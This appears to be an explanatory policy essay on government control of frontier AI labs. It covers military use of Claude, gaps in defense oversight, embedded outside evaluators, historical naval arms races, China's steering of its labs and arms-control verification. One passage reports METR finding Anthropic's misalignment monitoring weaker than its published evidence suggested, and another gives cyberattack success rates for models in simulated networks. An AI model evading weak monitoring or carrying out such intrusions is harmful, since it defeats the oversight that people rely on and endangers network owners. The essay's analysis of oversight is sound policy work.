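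Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, so it cannot find out whether Claude made a mistake that it might repeat for someone else. An aircraft manufacturer normally helps investigate a crash and can then warn other owners of the same plane. If Claude did contribute to the strike on Minab, Anthropic may never get to help investigate or warn other users.

Even asking how the military uses its models can be risky for an AI supplier, so one that wanted to keep its contracts would learn to ask less. Toh and Ayoub cite reports that the US military used Claude in the attack on Venezuela that captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. One of the Pentagon's complaints against Anthropic was that an executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation.

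The government could solve much of this without telling the public anything, by letting a few cleared lab employees read the records of a serious failure and use what they learn to train the next model. Without permission to use it, the people who knew about the fault could not fix it.

### Who can still check?

Several official bodies can examine defense spending on AI, but the type of funding and contract affects what they can do. The Pentagon has requested most of its new AI money through reconciliation, and it prefers to buy software through other transaction agreements.

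| Who checks | Effect of reconciliation funding | Effect of other transaction agreements | Effect of classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | One vote for several years, with few conditions | Fewer standard records to examine | A few leaders may know much more than other members |
| Government auditors | They can still follow the money | Fewer cost records, and audit rights with exceptions | They need clearances, and their reports may be secret |
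| Inspector general | Little direct effect | Incomplete lists of agreements | The defense secretary can stop some investigations |
| Weapons testers | A rush to spend can leave less time for tests | A prototype can go into use before full testing | Results may be secret |
| Courts | Little direct effect | Losing bidders have fewer ways to protest | The government can withhold evidence |
| Outside evaluators | None | Access depends on the agreement | They need clearance and permission to publish |

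Congress normally has its best opportunity for oversight each year, when the Pentagon needs a new appropriation. Members can hold hearings, demand reports and cut a program if its officials refuse to answer. Reconciliation weakens this threat because the money lasts longer. The Pentagon can spend the 2025 package until September 2029. Senators can also strike parts of a reconciliation bill that do not affect the budget, so it is hard to attach rules on testing models or how the military may use them.

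Members of Congress need no security clearance, but for the most sensitive programs the Pentagon can limit its reports to the leaders of the defense committees, who cannot discuss what they learn with most of their colleagues. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon often hides even basic information about its AI systems from Congress. Its lists of AI projects are secret, although unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023.

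Auditors check whether the government paid a fair price and got what it paid for. On an ordinary contract, a company may have to show its costs. Other transaction agreements drop many such rules, which is why startups like them. Congress's auditors can often examine a company's records under the larger agreements, with exceptions for firms that have not recently accepted government audits. Competitors can also expose how officials made a decision by filing a protest when they lose a contract. But under other transaction agreements, they can usually protest to Congress's auditors only about whether the Pentagon was entitled to use such an agreement.

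The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate the department from inside, including its classified projects. The law lets the defense secretary stop an investigation that involves intelligence or sensitive operations, but Congress must then be told. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the inspector general and more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies.

Congress created an independent office for weapons testing in 1983 because the military services had been evaluating their own weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. The office is also badly suited to AI models. It was set up to judge weapons such as tanks and missiles before full production, but AI models have no equivalent stage because their developers can replace them every few weeks. Toh and Ayoub warn that technology companies are gaining influence over how the Pentagon tests and oversees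 the systems they sell to it.

Courts can force the government to explain itself, as they did when Anthropic challenged the government's designations. But someone with a legal right to sue has to do so first, and a lab that wants a contract rarely will. The government can also withhold evidence by claiming that it contains state secrets. The Supreme Court approved this in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of men killed when an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment. The justices ruled without looking at the accident report, which became public decades later. It described poor maintenance and gave no details of the equipment.

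### Evaluators inside the labs

Private evaluators gained much better access in the fall of 2026. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

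OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

A review that METR published on October 20 shows why outside reviewers need access to unpublished material. It assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But after seeing material that was not public, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

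Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But bank examiners are public officials whom the banks have to let in, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. On a classified contract, Anthropic's invitation would not be enough, because the government would decide who had a need to know.

Outside testing of models before they go to the military would probably continue. METR could still examine the version Anthropic sells to the public, and most of what it learned about that model's abilities would apply to the military version. It would learn less about behavior that differs between the two versions, such as Claude Gov accepting some requests that the ordinary Claude would refuse.

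Outside evaluators might keep some access to the lab's internal records if they got clearances and the lab kept military work separate, but they probably wouldn't see how soldiers used the model. Their freedom to publish would be the hardest to keep, because an official can refuse to release a report by saying that it is secret, whereas a lab that now requests a narrow redaction has to consider its reputation.

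Oversight of the nuclear weapons plants is an encouraging precedent. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board posts its own inspectors at several plants, and the public can read their regular reports, which leave out secret details of the weapons and still describe leaks, broken equipment and staff mistakes. But Congress gave the board its access by law, so the operators cannot withdraw it. METR would need similar protection if a lab became mainly a defense contractor.

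### Does public money bring public duties?

Some people would expect a defense-funded lab to be more accountable than a private one. A private lab owes the public very little. It can refuse a journalist's questions, and the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it. Anthropic had to disclose its finances when it sold shares to the public, but investors mainly want to know whether they will make money. The government, by contrast, has to answer to Congress and the courts, and the Constitution limits how it may treat citizens.

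British history supports this view. Brewer found that scrutiny grew with the cost of war. After 1688 the crown needed new money almost constantly, so Parliament met every year, and from 1691 it appointed commissioners to examine the public accounts. Many of its members distrusted a large army and the taxes that paid for it. Brewer argues that their suspicion strengthened the state, because a government that had to show its accounts was harder to cheat and easier to lend to.

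Parliament could demand answers from the crown because the crown would soon need more money. A Pentagon that has several years of AI funding in advance is under less pressure to answer lawmakers. Public money comes with duties only if lawmakers attach them, and the fastest ways to pay a lab come with the fewest duties.

Secrecy already made military spending hard to oversee in 1711, when the commissioners found that the Duke of Marlborough, who commanded Britain's army against France, had taken yearly payments from the contractor who supplied its bread. Marlborough replied that he had spent the money on secret intelligence. The commissioners were mostly his political opponents and had good reason to doubt him, but they had little way to verify payments to spies.

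## Does state control in one country lead rivals to follow?

Rivalry could lead governments to tighten their control over AI labs in two ways. Officials may copy an arrangement that seems to work for a competitor, much as war pushed the rulers in Tilly's account to build similar states. They may also mistake a rival's precautions for preparations to attack, and respond with precautions that alarm the rival in turn. Political scientists call this second process the security dilemma, and it can leave every government in more danger even if none of them wants a war.

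The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defense and when outsiders cannot tell which a government is preparing for. AI that finds software flaws may meet both conditions. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all, and both search for flaws in the same way. The Cairo Review mentions reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Even if the agency had only been protecting American computers, Chinese officials would have found it hard to tell that its work was defensive.

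### The naval race of 1884 to 1914

Navies copied each other long before 1884. *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011) found that between 1840 and 1890 France usually innovated at sea and Britain quickly followed. *The Pursuit of Power* (McNeill, 1982) describes how Britain's private arms makers then became part of the rivalry.

McNeill starts with a scare in 1884, when the journalist W. T. Stead published articles claiming that the navy had become dangerously weak. A naval captain, John Fisher, had secretly given him information for them. Trade was depressed, and shipyards with no work wanted government contracts. The government found another £5.5 million, mostly for the navy, and the minister in charge argued that private yards should build the new ships because the yards were idle.

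In 1889 Parliament paid for 70 more ships and adopted the two-power standard, which required the navy to be at least as strong as the next two largest combined. France and Russia, which had those two navies, kept building, and Britain had another naval scare in 1893.

Arms makers also hired the officers who knew what the navy wanted. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis's *Armaments Firms, the State Procurement System, and the Naval Industrial Complex* describes how three shipbuilders formed the Coventry Ordnance Works in 1905 to challenge Armstrong and Vickers, which dominated the supply of heavy naval guns. Coventry's managing director, H. H. Mulliner, spent years warning ministers that the German arms maker Krupp was enlarging its factories. In 1909 the company replaced him with Reginald Bacon, who had just been the navy's director of ordnance. Fisher, by then head of the navy, complained of "our officers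 being seduced".

By that time Germany was the main rival. Its navy laws of 1898 and 1900 committed it to building a battle fleet. In 1906 Britain launched the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier designs obsolete. According to Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, this wiped out Britain's lead and gave Germany a chance to catch up. In 1909 the British government, fearing that Germany was catching up, approved four new battleships with provision for four more.

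The table combines two sets of figures from Lloyd-Jones and Lewis. The last column covers the British navy's orders for guns and munitions.

| Year | British funds for new warships (£ million) | German funds for new warships (£ million) | Private firms' share of British orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 48% |
| 1908–09 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 42% |
| 1909–10 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 41% |
| 1911–12 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 64% |
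| 1913–14 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 78% |

These figures only partly fit the security dilemma. Britain cut its spending after 1906, but German spending still rose by half in two years. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine argues that governments before 1914 deliberately used arms programs to deter and pressure rivals. If so, the two countries would probably have kept building even with a perfect understanding of each other's aims.

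The naval race did not lead Britain to take over its arms makers. Between 1909–10 and 1913–14, naval orders to the state's own ordnance factories rose only from £1.3 million to £1.5 million, while orders to private firms rose from £0.9 million to £5.2 million. Marchisio's *Battleships and Dividends* describes a longer shift from state arsenals to private firms in both Britain and Italy, and attributes it mainly to how fast weapons were changing. AI is changing even faster, which would favor private labs in the same way.

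Lloyd-Jones and Lewis conclude that the British firms did not profiteer and that they supplied the ships Britain needed to outbuild Germany. McNeill worried more about the whole system, in which admirals, manufacturers and war planners each acted for sensible reasons but together made Europe harder to govern. Edgerton (2008) writes in *The British military-industrial complex in history* that peace campaigners between the world wars blamed the private arms trade and won a Royal Commission to investigate it. The commission's 1936 report rejected a state monopoly.

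### How China steers its labs

China has not taken over its AI labs either. It steers them by controlling things they need, such as permission to operate, computing power and government customers. Developers must register their models with regulators, who can also open cybersecurity reviews or give companies informal instructions. Officials can also use Communist Party channels to influence companies the state doesn't own.

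The Chinese state is also building much of the country's computing infrastructure. According to the Cairo Review, the agency that supervises China's largest state-owned companies is pushing them to expand their computing capacity. The latest five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services, the leasing of computing power, model evaluation, and a national system for monitoring and distributing capacity. A lab that wants some of this capacity has good reason to follow official priorities. Its owners can still make money, and a 2025 law reaffirmed that private companies are an important part of the economy.

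In the categories used for the American labs, the Chinese government directs how models are used and released and is an important customer and supplier, but it is rarely an owner. Beijing risks adding so many demands that it slows the labs down.

Sources agree less about the labs' military ties. The Cairo Review found "no evidence" that they had been deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex. Katja Bego takes a different view in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...* (2026), a paper for Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute. She points out that under its policy of "civil–military fusion", China expects private companies to help modernize the armed forces. Citing Reuters, she writes that DeepSeek's models underpin some of the military's experiments with autonomous drones and are spreading through its other systems.

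Both accounts could be right, because DeepSeek releases its models openly and the Chinese military can download and adapt them without the company's help. An unnamed American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported the military, but the US government did not publish proof. Outsiders know much more about the American labs, which have announced defense contracts. Anthropic has also placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, according to the Cairo Review.

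The clearest case of American controls prompting Chinese state action is in chipmaking. Since 2019 the United States has worked to keep China from buying the most advanced machines made by ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment is essential for making the best chips. China responded with a state-funded effort to build its own machines. Reuters called the effort China's "Manhattan Project" and reported in December 2025 that it had made significant technical progress. China had long wanted to be self-reliant, so the restrictions probably sped up an existing policy.

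People in China and the United States often see the other country's labs as part of its military. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington would not let a company's values limit its use of AI. American analysts often treat Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. The Cairo Review argues that both groups overlook how much each government is still struggling to control its labs. But the American labs have encouraged Chinese suspicion. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic urged policymakers to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

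### What other governments are doing

European governments are rearming quickly. Bego reports that EU countries spent about €381 billion on defense in 2025, nearly double what they spent a decade earlier. By some estimates, venture capital investment in European AI with military uses rose by about 80% in a year, but from a low base. Investment in defense technology in the United States is still about three times as high as in NATO's European members combined.

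Russia's invasion of Ukraine started this, but Europeans have also become less sure of the United States. In February 2025, the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink during negotiations over minerals. In a March 2026 poll, 86% of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington would suddenly restrict Europe's access to important technology.

Three months later the US government did restrict it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the order required a license before any foreigner could use Fable 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the model off for everyone, including government users in allied countries. Before foreign access returned on July 1, France's president had warned that Europeans could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

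Woodward and Rogoyski compare state control of frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States let the whole world use GPS but kept the ability to deny access in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although most of its members were American allies. Russia restored its system and China built one, and together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars.

An independent frontier lab would be much harder to build than a navigation system. Most of the programs below come from Woodward and Rogoyski's survey.

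| Government | Main effort | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | A Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies | Foreign chips and frontier models |
| European Union | A plan to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips and expensive electricity |
| United Arab Emirates | The open Falcon models and about $148 billion of AI investment since early 2024 | American chips, on terms that limit cooperation with China |
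| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN, a state-backed company with more than $100 billion of planned investment | American technology and the rules attached to it |
| India | Models for Indian languages and public digital services | Foreign capital and chips |
| Japan | Its own models and computing as a fallback | International supply chains |

Britain's £500 million would pay for about two weeks of the computing that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. Each planned EU site would have less than a fifth as many chips as Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest AI data center. The United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. About 70% of the national projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually American. A government that builds a data center to avoid American cloud companies may therefore still depend on American chips.

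A government can run someone else's model on its own computers much more easily than it can build its own. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of running one at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of the best open models are Chinese.

The Cairo Review expects American restrictions to make those models more attractive. One of them, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, can carry out some cyberattacks but is less capable than the best closed models. In a joint British and American government test, it broke through a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. On a separate set of 41 recent software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, whereas the leading closed models did so about 20 times on average.

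Relying on Chinese models also has political risks. In July, American officials were reportedly considering limits on access to them, and Beijing could decide to keep the next generation of models private. A government that had saved a copy of a model could keep using it, but the copy would gradually fall behind newer ones.

The evidence that customers are worried is stronger than the evidence that they are leaving. The Dutch defense ministry is building its own cloud for classified data, and the European satellite company Eutelsat has won orders from buyers who do not want to rely on Starlink. But Anthropic kept growing rapidly in the third quarter of 2026, just after the withdrawal. That growth could hide some losses among foreign governments, but it suggests that most customers will accept a political risk to use a better model, at least while they have access.

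### One national project or several companies?

A single American project would end the race between American labs, but it might make the race with China worse. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighs these effects along with those on security and the concentration of power in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* It calls the overall answer very unclear but tentatively opposes a single project.

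The merger's effect on the AI race depends largely on how China responds. If Chinese leaders saw the merger as the start of a weapons program, they might spend more on their own labs or combine them. Regulation could slow the race between American companies without merging them, if it applied to all of them.

Security is the best argument for merging the labs into one project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND report that found that, without state help, it may be impossible to keep determined governments from stealing a model. If several labs have equally dangerous models, a thief needs to break into only the worst-protected one. But a single project might have as many staff and computers to protect as several labs, and it could attract larger attacks sooner. The government could also help several companies protect their models, although that would cost more.

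Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. When several labs compete, customers can leave one that abuses its position, and officials can compare what different companies tell them. A single project would have no domestic rival, and the government in charge of it might have access to much better AI than its own courts, legislature and citizens. One way to reduce this danger would be to have a central project train the most powerful base models and license them to competing companies, which would develop and sell the products. The project would still need close supervision, because it could favor some licensees or keep its best model for itself.

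Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that several countries share control. The United States, its allies and private companies would start with a pilot project, add money if it worked, and gradually bring in the remaining frontier projects. Allies would have less reason to build their own labs if they were guaranteed a share of the results and a say in decisions. After the events of 2025 and 2026, they would probably want a legal right to keep using the models even during a dispute with Washington.

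In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson compares America's lead in AI with its monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. He thinks China has good reason to fear a cyberattack while it is behind, and might act first. It could, for example, claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, as a step toward controlling the factories that make nearly all the most advanced chips. Ferguson wants AI companies to agree to stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public, though he does not ask them to merge. He also wants the American and Chinese governments to agree to keep models like Mythos from spreading.

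The history of the atomic bomb gives reason to doubt Ferguson's expectation that China will negotiate because it is weaker. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control and giving up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union was far behind and vulnerable, but it refused and built its own bomb. Ferguson notes that Moscow was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up. China may also see less need for a deal, because the American lead in AI is probably a matter of months and Chinese labs already have good models.

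### Would state control make agreements easier?

A government that controlled its labs could make promises to rivals on their behalf, without having to persuade several chief executives to stop a training run. But a government can make such promises without owning the companies. In 1922 the five main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, although private yards had built many of them. Navies were the only customers for battleships, so governments could stop construction by canceling orders. Frontier labs have millions of other customers, so a government would need a law to stop their training runs.

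State control could make it harder to check whether a rival was keeping its word. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its program through Biopreparat, a state organization that posed as a civilian drug maker. Nobody outside had the right to inspect it. A secret government project would have few of the investors, customers and cloud suppliers who may notice what a commercial lab is doing. Amazon's cloud business, for example, reportedly alerted American officials to the problem with Fable 5.

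Belfield would check the computers instead of relying on witnesses. Frontier training needs large data centers, and for many steps in making the chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. Under his plan, inspectors would receive reports on how the largest data centers were using their chips. They could also send a mathematical puzzle to a randomly chosen chip, and a late answer might mean the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. Only countries that accepted the rules could import advanced chips.

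The plan would work equally well for state and private data centers, as long as inspectors could get in. It has two weaknesses. China would have less reason to accept inspections in return for chips if it learned to make advanced chips itself. And training methods keep improving. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so after *t* months it is

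C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8),

where C₀ is the amount needed today. After two years, a model of the same ability would take only an eighth as much computing. A treaty that required countries to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that Belfield discusses, could miss a model that would have required a declaration two years earlier. The negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time they did, inspectors would have more data centers to check.
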